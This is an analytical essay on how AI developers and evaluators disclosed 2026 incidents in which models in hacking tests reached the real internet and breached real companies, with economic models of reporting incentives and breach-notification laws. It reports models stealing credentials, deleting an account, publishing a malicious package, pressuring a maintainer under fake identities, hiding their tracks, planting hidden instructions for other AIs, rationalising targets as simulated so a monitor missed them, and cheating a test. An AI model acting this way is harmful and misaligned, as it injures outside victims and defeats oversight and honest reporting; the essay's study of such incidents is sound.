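All the intrusions happened during capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the models could reach the internet. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic gave fuller details on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

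The intrusion by Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious effects. In four runs, the model failed to find the flag, came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and attacked that company instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In one run it also deleted a user's account, a deletion Anthropic had not mentioned in its July post.

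Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed it within about an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of those systems, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's database.

The test environment shut down an internal research model's assigned target machine after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 possible replacements and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

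In August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had cut itself off from its target by giving the target a conflicting network address. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software made the command fail, and seven later attempts also failed. The model then got into an outsider's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

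The models left some traces. PyPI's security systems had caught the package, and Opus 4.7 found that its victim's user list included accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other runs had created. An administrator who noticed such a name might have guessed that it came from a hacking exercise, but would have had no reason to think of Anthropic. If each of the three victims had a 10% chance of noticing the intrusion, and investigators then had a 10% chance of tracing it, there was about a 3% chance that at least one case would lead back to Anthropic. With the costs used earlier, silence would have cost $3 million on average and reporting $20 million, so a company that cared only about money would not have reported.

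### Why a company might prefer not to look

Anthropic might not have searched either. The offenders in Kaplow and Shavell's model know what they have done and only have to decide whether to confess. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies firms that have to investigate before they know whether they have broken the rules.

The Coors Brewing Company is a real example. During a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, Coors discovered that spilled beer was giving off harmful and illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. It disclosed this, and the state's health department sought more than $1 million in fines. The department would never have known about the emissions if Coors had not looked.

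In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm can pay for an investigation and then decide whether to fix what it finds. Investigating makes the regulator more likely to learn of the harm, because it creates documents and gives employees something to leak. The firm therefore investigates too little. Some of the harms it finds will be too expensive to fix, and the investigation makes a fine for them more likely. The firm also gains less than society does from fixing the others. Suppose a violation does $10 million of harm, and the regulator catches half of the firms that have investigated but only a quarter of those that haven't. If the fine is $20 million, a firm that has investigated faces an expected fine of $10 million, equal to the harm. A firm that hasn't investigated faces an expected fine of only $5 million, so finding and fixing the problem is worth at most $5 million to it, even though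 doing so would spare others $10 million of harm.

Anthropic paid to search its unread transcripts and took the bad publicity, while the benefits went mainly to the victims. Once they knew about the intrusions, they could change their stolen passwords and close the security holes before a criminal found them.

An example shows how strong the incentive can be. A hypothetical company thinks there is a 50% chance that its old records contain an incident, and searching them would cost $1 million. Reporting an incident would cost $20 million. If the company knew about an incident and deliberately stayed silent, exposure would cost $100 million, compared with $50 million if it had never known. Outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering an incident in unread records, which rises to 15% if the company has searched, because the search creates memos and witnesses.

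After a rival's disclosure, outsiders know what to look for, so the chance of discovery rises to 30% if the company hasn't read its records and 40% if it has searched them. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse, so the cost of exposure for a company that didn't search rises to $80 million.

| Choice | Expected cost before the rival's disclosure ($ million) | Expected cost afterwards ($ million) |
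|---|---|---|
| Leave the records unread | 0.5 × 5% × 50 = 1.25 | 0.5 × 30% × 80 = 12 |
| Search, and report any incident | 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 | 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 |
| Search, and stay silent | 1 + 0.5 × 15% × 100 = 8.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 40% × 100 = 21 |

Before the disclosure, not searching the records is by far the cheapest choice. A discount for self-reporting would do little to change that, because searching and reporting would become cheaper only if the cost of reporting fell from $20 million to below $500,000. Such discounts work best on companies that already know they have something to report. After the disclosure, searching and reporting becomes the cheapest choice by a small margin.

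Pfaff and Sanchirico would charge higher fines to firms that have not investigated. In the $10 million case above, the fine would be $20 million for a firm that had investigated and $40 million for one that hadn't, so the expected fine would be $10 million for both. The firm that investigated would get the lower fine even if it had neither fixed nor reported the problem.

A regulator usually can't tell which firms have investigated, so the paper looks for signs the regulator can observe, such as how it found out about the harm. In the paper's example, the regulator catches 30% of firms that have investigated and 15% of those that have not. A revealing internal document plays a part in 70% of the cases against firms that investigated, but in only 20% of the cases against firms that didn't. The regulator can then fine a firm one and a third times the harm if there is such a document and eight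 times the harm if there isn't. Both kinds of firm now expect to pay exactly the harm they caused, so investigating no longer raises a firm's expected fine. (The paper's prose puts the lower fine at a third of the harm, but the sums balance only at one and a third.) For an AI developer, the revealing document might be a memo from a transcript review. If there were no such memo and a victim caught the developer through the victim's own network logs, the developer would pay the higher rate.

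Another proposal, which Pfaff and Sanchirico call inverse negligence, adds a surcharge for any harm that the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. This suits sandbox failures well because an open internet route is easy to close, and any developer that knew of one would close it. The surcharge would therefore fall on developers that had not checked.

Searching is also easier for an AI developer than for a factory operator, so its difficulty is a weaker excuse. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite an oil company that had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four plants in Texas. Anthropic searched a similar number of runs in about two days because it could use AI to read them.

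### Why Anthropic searched anyway

OpenAI's disclosure is the only motive Anthropic has documented for the search. Anthropic wrote that it looked in particular for tests in which Claude, like OpenAI's models, could reach the internet when it should not have been able to, which shows that the similarity between the two companies' tests also shaped the search. That similarity probably worried Anthropic, since a company that runs the same kind of test can easily imagine the same kind of failure.

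No public document shows that Anthropic feared a leak. It had some reason to, because PyPI had removed the package, security companies had scanned it, and Irregular also worked for other developers and might have found the same fault in their tests. But on 23 July Anthropic didn't yet know that it had anything to hide. Fear of a leak better explains the decision to publish, made after Irregular and the victims had been told, than the decision to search.

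Company policy may also have been a motive. Anthropic had described the Mythos escape in April without outside pressure, and its July post mentioned its "blameless postmortem culture", which means studying failures without looking for individuals to punish. This may explain why it reported so quickly and fully once it had something to report, but not why it searched when it did. The January transcript had been in the company's records for about six months, and no policy had led anyone to check it for signs of an intrusion.

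Anthropic may also have had a financial motive. It filed for a stock-market listing in October, according to a caption in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A company about to sell shares would rather find its own liabilities than have investors find them afterwards. This is an inference from the dates, and nothing Anthropic has published directly supports it.

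Of these motives, only the rival's disclosure was new in the week of the search. Whether Anthropic acted out of worry, conscience or calculation, the disclosure led it to warn organisations that would otherwise probably never have learned why their systems had been entered.

### What the first search missed

Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had a large volume of transcripts, so it relied on AI agents to search them. The agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, and they contained the January incident. The independent review therefore led to the discovery of an intrusion before METR had published anything, because it required Anthropic to organize its records.

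The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. These included records from training and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

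This is reassuring, but Anthropic's own tests are a reason for caution about AI reviewers. One of its existing monitors, which also uses a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The wider search used a different process and did find the PyPI incident again, but a model's written excuses for its behaviour may still mislead the model that later reads the transcript.

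### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic judged the failure to be mainly operational because it thought the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was blaming two alignment problems as well as poor operational security. On 9 September it withdrew its July judgement. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed, and that wanting to disclose promptly had limited its first analysis.

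The new judgement rests on several experiments. Researchers took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the PyPI run and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to uploading the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. If a mistaken belief had been the whole explanation, the new evidence should have made the model stop more often. Only a flat statement that the machine was on the public internet made it abandon that route every time.

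Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It did not conclude that Mythos 5 had knowingly lied. Tools meant to read a model's internal state gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic considered the results inconclusive.

A second finding that had encouraged Anthropic in July also turned out to be weaker than it seemed. The research model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. But when researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

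The correction matters to other developers because the right remedy depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes its monitoring code. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough if the model was only confused, but a model that meant to escape oversight will find a way around it. A developer that read only Anthropic's July post might have checked only its network settings. After the September correction, it would also have a reason to test how its models behave when a task is impossible and they can access the real internet.

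### Speed against accuracy

An early report is likely to contain mistakes, and the company has a motive to make some of them. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* observes that the laboratory has the fastest access to the technical evidence but is under commercial and political pressure to offer a coherent story. Anthropic's mistake in July fits that pattern, since it made the company's models look better than they were. One mistake can't establish a bias, though, and on 10 September Anthropic corrected two details in the new assessment that had made the incidents look slightly worse than they were. PyPI had removed the package in under an hour, not in about 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several.

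Waiting for the September assessment would not have avoided the trade-off, because the victims would have gone another 44 days without knowing that a model had taken their credentials. But this urgency was a much stronger reason to report the incident early than to judge the models' fault early, since the victims needed to know what the model had accessed, and that did not depend on why it had done so. Anthropic could have given them those facts in July, published an outline, and said that it did not yet know how far the models themselves were at fault.

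A first verdict can also keep circulating after it has been corrected. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That is accurate about how the models got online, but Anthropic changed its mind about what they did once they were online.

If customers and courts take a company's revised diagnosis of an incident as proof that the first one was dishonest, the company's safest course is to publish late or leave its mistakes uncorrected. They would do better to judge an early report by what the company could have known at the time and how firmly it stated what it couldn't know. By that standard, the July timeline and the list of intrusions hold up fairly well, but the claims about what Claude believed do not. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting those claims itself, since it held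 nearly all the evidence against them.

### Disclosure as marketing

A sceptic could see all this as advertising. A company that announces that its models broke into real systems suggests to customers and investors that the models are powerful, and doing so voluntarily makes it look responsible. Anthropic's July post ended with a list of differences from OpenAI's incident, most of them flattering to Anthropic, and its September assessment used the findings to argue for slowing frontier AI development. Anthropic also chose how to word its accounts and did not name the victims.

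Parts of the record fit this view poorly. The models got in with basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, which does little to advertise their hacking skill. The September assessment also contains unflattering admissions. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises meant to teach it to accept limits. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now believes that omitting the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this.

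A self-interested disclosure can also be true and useful. If good publicity offsets some of the harm to a company from reporting, more companies will report, and the victims benefit whatever the motive. The more serious worry is that companies will report selectively, because they gain good publicity from incidents that make their models look impressive or their staff look diligent, but not from incidents that are merely embarrassing. Pfaff and Sanchirico saw a similar danger in reducing penalties for disclosed violations, since a firm might report its milder violations in the hope that the regulator would look less hard for the worst ones. Readers can't detect this selection from the published reports alone. They need either an independent investigator who has seen the unpublished cases or a rule, fixed in advance, about what the company must publish.

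### METR's access

Anthropic has promised both. On 28 July, METR set out what a thorough outside investigation of such incidents should answer and what access it might need. METR had relevant experience. Its May report drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

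The terms Anthropic announced on 9 September are broader than those OpenAI gave its investigators. METR may examine transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents took place, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement covers all four incidents. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic said it intended to allow as much time as METR thought necessary.

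Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended on 4 November. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early December, so the revised diagnosis is still based on Anthropic's own analysis.

Anthropic's announcement covered access and time but did not mention who may cut the final text. The terms have varied in METR's other work for the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a light review, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that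 it wanted to keep back information that could help other developers move faster. METR did have the right to tell readers that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. A similar right in the incident review would let readers judge how much of the evidence they were missing.

Wide access to incident transcripts also creates a security risk, because they can contain victims' passwords and personal data. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

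### The promise of regular reports

In September Anthropic also promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, seems to be the first report to follow from this promise. It describes four kinds of behaviour. Models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a token or a fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Anthropic rated these as much less severe than the intrusions. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request.

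As Hoefer recounts, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy would not load, the model submitted the real form on the State Department's website. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic notified every agency involved and briefed the White House.

These incidents were minor, and by the earlier formula reporting them should have had little downside for Anthropic, but they still had consequences for the whole industry. The White House's new AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. Within days it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for this. Other developers may come to blame one company's voluntary report for their own new obligations, which would give them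 a reason to discourage the next one.

On 23 October Anthropic published another long account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so it has kept to the publication pace it promised. It does not appear to have published the criteria. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a month with no report means that nothing happened or that Anthropic judged an incident too minor to report.

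## Meta, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute: incidents that others already knew about

Anthropic gave up some control over who else would find out when it told Irregular on 27 July 2026 that Claude models had reached the internet from Irregular's tests. Irregular ran similar tests for Anthropic's competitors, and neither OpenAI nor Meta was the first to know about its own model's incident. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July of an intrusion by one of OpenAI's models, and notified Meta on a date Meta did not give. On 5 August a news site reported Meta's incident and Meta confirmed it.

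### How Meta's incident became public

The Information, a technology news site, was the first to report that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked into another company, citing people familiar with the matter. One of them said the model had also changed that company's internal systems. Meta's earliest known comment is a spokesperson's reply to The Information. Reuters' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026) relayed the reply the same day and noted that Meta had not yet answered Reuters. Meta then confirmed the incident more widely, according to a longer Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

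In a letter to Meta's chief executive on 7 August, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) referred to "Meta's disclosure, dated August 5". Calling it a disclosure gives Meta too much credit, because the company was answering a journalist who already had the story. Meta may have been preparing its own announcement, but there is no public evidence of this.

Meta said it learned of the incident from Irregular, and it promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts (Maundrill, 2026, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*). If Irregular notified Meta and OpenAI at about the same time, Meta had known for roughly a week. OpenAI published six days after it was notified, so a week would not have been unusually slow.

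Meta did not say when the victim was told. Blunt Rochester asked the company for a time-stamped account that included this date, and whether it had notified any federal agency. She wanted answers by 7 September.

The public got few other details. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Meta did explain that it had told the model to hack a fictitious company and that the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). But Meta had not confirmed the alleged changes to the victim's systems, as Robinson (2026), in *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, pointed out. In late August it had still not elaborated, according to Frenkel,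 in *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

Meta benefited from reporting third because it could say that its model had exploited a security flaw "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", which made the incident sound like part of an industry problem that readers already knew about. Reporting is less harmful to a company when others have already done it, so every client of a shared evaluator has a reason to hope that another client will go first. But by waiting, Meta lost the chance to choose which facts the public heard first, and the most damaging allegation came from an unnamed source.

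### One evaluator, several clients

Irregular is a Tel Aviv company that tests models for the large developers before release. Anthropic reported that all four of its intrusions happened in tests built by the same partner. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, explains how one fault affected several clients. Its engineers invented a company name for a test without realising that the name matched a real domain. Models from a few clients then attacked that domain because the test environment had an open route to the internet.

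This makes the clients' incidents hard to keep separate. If Anthropic tells a victim that Claude was in its systems and the victim checks its logs, the victim may also find activity from another developer's model. It probably couldn't identify that developer from the logs, but it could ask Irregular who else had run the test.

An outside evaluator also increases the number of people who know. Irregular has roughly 45 employees, according to Frenkel. If all of them knew about a client's incident and each had a 1% chance of ever telling an outsider, the chance that at least one would tell would be about 36%. Including the ten people inside the developer from the earlier example, each with a 3% chance of talking, raises it to about 53%. This estimate probably overstates the risk from Irregular's staff, since not all of them would know, but it leaves out the victim and the other clients.

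Other clients may announce their incidents for their own reasons, and this can expose a client that has said nothing. Suppose two clients have had similar incidents and each independently has a 50% chance of announcing it, so the chance that at least one does is 75%. If journalists then look into the evaluator and find a third client's incident 40% of the time, that client has a 30% chance of being exposed this way. This is above the 20% threshold even if all its own employees stay silent.

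OpenAI gave journalists such a clue on 4 August, when it disclosed its own intrusion in an Irregular test and added that Irregular had told it about related incidents "involving other labs" (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic was the only other lab to have announced one by then, so the plural suggested that there was at least one more, though it may have been loose wording. The Information reported Meta's incident the next day. Its sources could have worked at Meta, Irregular, the victim or elsewhere, and nothing public shows which.

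### What Irregular told its clients and the public

Irregular told its clients about the incidents but would not give the public a full list. When a reporter asked whether any other clients had had the same problem, a spokesperson said the company could not "go into further details", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. An evaluator that named its clients' failures without permission would soon lose most of its clients. Irregular had also caused part of the problem, so a full list would have embarrassed it too.

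Readers cannot tell from Irregular's August post whether a fourth client had an undisclosed incident. Irregular wrote that it had "timed this report to follow public comments from all relevant customers", which, taken literally, means that none did. But it also wrote that the timing had allowed only "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures, and its audit was still going on.

Irregular also argued that the disclosures by its clients were "not materially separate incidents", because they all came from one test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several events one incident. Woodward is right. Counting all intrusions with the same cause as one incident weakens the incentive to report, because a developer can tell itself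 that a competitor has already disclosed the incident, even though the developer's own victim may have heard nothing.

Irregular wrote that it had made sure the affected parties were notified, though it gave no dates. The Record was therefore wrong in one of its criticisms, that Irregular had not said whether anyone had notified the victims. Irregular also estimated that such events occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Their rarity and late timing help explain why neither Irregular nor its clients noticed sooner, but outsiders can't work out how many events there were without knowing the number of simulations.

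### The UK AI Security Institute's report

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, had a different kind of incident in the same week. It was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, states that between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

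Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to put malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files containing malicious code and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. Separately, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

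GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, though the set-up did not work. AISI found no harm from any of the 19 actions. The maintainer had refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it had opened it only in an isolated environment.

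Outsiders had therefore noticed the attack, but tracing it to AISI would have been much harder because the agent had used false identities and Tor. If there was a 90% chance that somebody would notice the attack and a 10% chance that they could then trace it, the chance of discovery would have been 9%. A company that considered only expected cost might have kept quiet.

The developers learned of the activity after AISI did. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after finding it and one day before publishing. OpenAI published a statement the same day as AISI. It described both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions, noted that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, and promised to review its approach to outside testing, including how evaluators notify it of incidents. It attributed the other 17 actions to "another lab", which AISI named as Anthropic.

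| Incident | Who learned of it, and how | Date learned | Date public | First to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Irregular's tests | Anthropic, from its own search | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI model in an Irregular test | OpenAI, from Irregular | 29 July | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Meta model in an Irregular test | Meta, from Irregular | Not stated | 5 August | The Information |
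| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests | AISI, from its own monitoring | 28 July | 4 August | AISI, with OpenAI the same day |

A developer that gives a model to an outside evaluator no longer decides alone whether an incident becomes public. If Anthropic had said nothing about the AISI tests, the public would still have learned what Mythos 5 did.

### Why a public evaluator reports more readily

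AISI has no customers to lose and no share price. A model deceiving strangers is a product problem for the company that made it but a research result for AISI, which described the behaviour as exactly what it exists to uncover. In the earlier formula, the cost of reporting (R) may be close to zero for such a body, or even negative if a striking finding strengthens the case for its budget. In that case, reporting is in its interest however small the chance of discovery.

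AISI did have something to lose, because it was partly at fault. It admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. It also depends on developers, who let it switch off filters that ordinary users cannot. If they withdrew that permission because its reports embarrassed them, AISI could no longer measure what their models can do without those filters.

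A public evaluator also has a bias, since it looks better if the model gets most of the blame. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to describing such agents as "going rogue", a phrase that can hide the human decisions that made the incident possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker). AISI had misconfigured some prompts, which made it appear that the agent could solve the task only by going outside its limits. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still misbehaved.

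AISI investigated this question further in simulated copies of the original exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 23 October 2026) reported that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid justifications for this. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

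The researchers found similar results in models from other providers, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, so other developers have reason to search their own records. The results also weaken the explanation OpenAI gave in August, that its model attacked a real website in Irregular's test after "mistaking it to be part of the simulated environment". If a transcript shows a model reasoning that its target is simulated, the developer should not treat that as proof of an innocent mistake.

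### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) argued that companies with something to hide may be unable to benefit from silence. They considered a seller who knows the quality of its product and can keep quiet about it, but cannot lie because buyers can check its claims.

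Suppose five AI developers have all searched their records and found zero, one, two, three and four incidents. Customers know the range but not which company is which. If all five stay silent, customers assume each has had two, the average, so the developers with zero and one do better by publishing. The three silent companies now average three incidents, so the developer with two publishes as well. The remaining two average 3.5, which gives the developer with three a reason to publish. Only the developer with four stays silent, and everyone can work out its number. Economists call this process unravelling.

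If unravelling worked for AI incidents, no law would need to compel reports. But it works only if publishing itself has no drawbacks for the company, outsiders can check the company's claims, and they know it has information to give.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) models a market in which investors cannot tell whether a company's managers have received any news. Managers who have none cannot prove it, so investors cannot distinguish them from managers who are hiding bad news.

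Suppose companies are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a quarter of managers do not know their company's value. Investors will then price a silent company at about 33. Managers who know their company is worth more than that will disclose its value, and those who know it is worth less will keep quiet. The silent group includes the uninformed quarter, whose companies are worth 50 on average, and an equal number of managers with bad news, whose companies average about 17. Together these companies average about 33, which matches the price. Those with bad news benefit because investors cannot tell them apart from companies whose managers are uninformed.

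As investors become surer that managers are informed, silence protects fewer managers with bad news. If only 4% of managers lack information, the price of a silent company falls to about 17, and only managers whose news would push the price below that gain from silence.

In a version for AI developers, the answer depends on which developers have searched for incidents. Suppose that half of 100 developers have had an incident. Those that search and find nothing announce it, while those that find an incident and those that have not searched say nothing.

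| Developers that searched | Silent developers | Share of silent developers that had an incident | Share of silent developers knowingly hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 60 | 83% | 67% |
| 50 | 75 | 67% | 33% |
| 20 | 90 | 56% | 11% |

If every company has searched for incidents, silence implies that a company found one. If only a fifth have searched, silence raises the estimated chance of an incident from 50% to 56%, and eight out of nine silent companies don't know of any incident.

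In Dye's model, chance determines whether managers are informed, but an AI developer can choose to stay uninformed by leaving its transcripts unread. Pfaff and Sanchirico showed why a company may prefer this even if nobody is watching. Dye's argument also implies that customers will hardly punish the company, since they cannot tell it apart from the many others that have not read their transcripts.

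In late July, KQED warned that silence from Meta and other developers did not show that nothing had happened. Meta may have known no more than its customers did at that point, but once Irregular notified it, it had something to disclose. Outsiders could not tell, because they did not know whom Irregular had notified. Irregular refused to say whether other clients were affected, which gave any silent client the cover that Dye described and put clients with nothing to disclose under the same suspicion.

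### Developers that have reported nothing

As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind, xAI, Microsoft and Mistral do not appear to have said publicly whether they had searched their test records for intrusions. This does not mean that they searched and found nothing, or that they told nobody, since Google had given METR non-public information for its May report.

Chinese developers have been similarly quiet. In the nearest case, an outside tester, the American firm Frontier Security, found that Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 had fetched the answers to a cyber test from GitHub. Robinson rightly separates this from the intrusions, because the model cheated on a test without breaking into anyone's systems. Moonshot had released the model's weights, so outsiders could test it without asking the company, and Moonshot could not control what they published.

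No developer appears to have announced that it searched thoroughly and found no incidents. Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that such a company should be the first to disclose its result. Perhaps every developer that searched found an incident. But a company that found none would also gain little from an announcement that customers could not check, and it would look careless or dishonest if somebody later found an incident.

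Anthropic and OpenAI came closest to reporting that they had found nothing, but both had already disclosed incidents. Anthropic's wider search found no further cases as severe as its four intrusions. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it had found no other activity comparable to the Hugging Face attack, and the next day Irregular told it about another intrusion. That intrusion does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement, because it was less serious than the attack. Still, a developer's search of its own records can miss incidents in tests that others ran.

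The size of a testing programme also affects whether a developer has anything to report. Anthropic's July review found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If another developer's tests had the same fault and intrusion rate, the chance of at least one intrusion would be about 35% in 10,000 runs and about 99% in 100,000. The true odds could be quite different, since four of Anthropic's six runs involved the same victim and rates vary between models. But a small developer that reports no intrusions is more likely to have had none than a company that tests on Anthropic's scale and also reports none.

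Asking developers directly can remove some of the ambiguity. Blunt Rochester asked Meta whether any of its models had previously gained unauthorised access to the internet or to outside systems, and if so, why it had not disclosed this. Customers could ask every developer the same question, along with which records the developer had searched and whether these included tests run by outside evaluators. A company could still answer that it had not looked, but customers would then know this instead of assuming that it had.

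## Data breach notification laws

A developer can choose whether to answer a customer who asks about hidden incidents, but breach notification laws require an organisation to tell people or authorities when someone gains unauthorised access to data it holds. California passed the first such law in 2002, and every other US state has since followed, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Legislators were thinking of identity theft. The original California statute, which the law firm Steptoe reproduces, records the attorney general's view that victims must act quickly to limit the damage. The laws therefore cover stolen licence numbers in detail but are poorly suited to incidents such as an escaped AI agent.

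### What the main rules require

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code, section 1798.82 | The business that owns or licenses the data | Affected Californians, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | 30 days after discovering or hearing of the breach; 15 more days for the attorney general's copy | An unauthorised person acquires certain kinds of personal information |
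| GDPR, articles 33 and 34 (EU) | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | The data protection regulator, and the individuals if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the regulator; "without undue delay" for individuals | A security breach affecting personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (US) | Public companies | Investors, in a public filing | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors |
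| CIRCIA (US, not yet in force) | Larger organisations in critical infrastructure | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours after reasonably believing it happened; 24 hours after paying a ransom | A serious cyber incident |

GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) contains the current text of California's breach notification law. The law defines personal information as a name plus an item such as a Social Security number, driving licence number or medical record, or a username or email address plus its password. The 30-day notification limit is new in 2026, but a business may take longer if the police need it to or if it is still working out the scope of the breach.

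The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information about an identifiable person. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* lists destruction, loss and alteration of data as breaches, along with unauthorised access. A company that misses the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator must explain the delay, according to GDPR.eu's *Art. 33 GDPR*. It can send the details in stages, and it must keep a record of every breach, including those too minor to report. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

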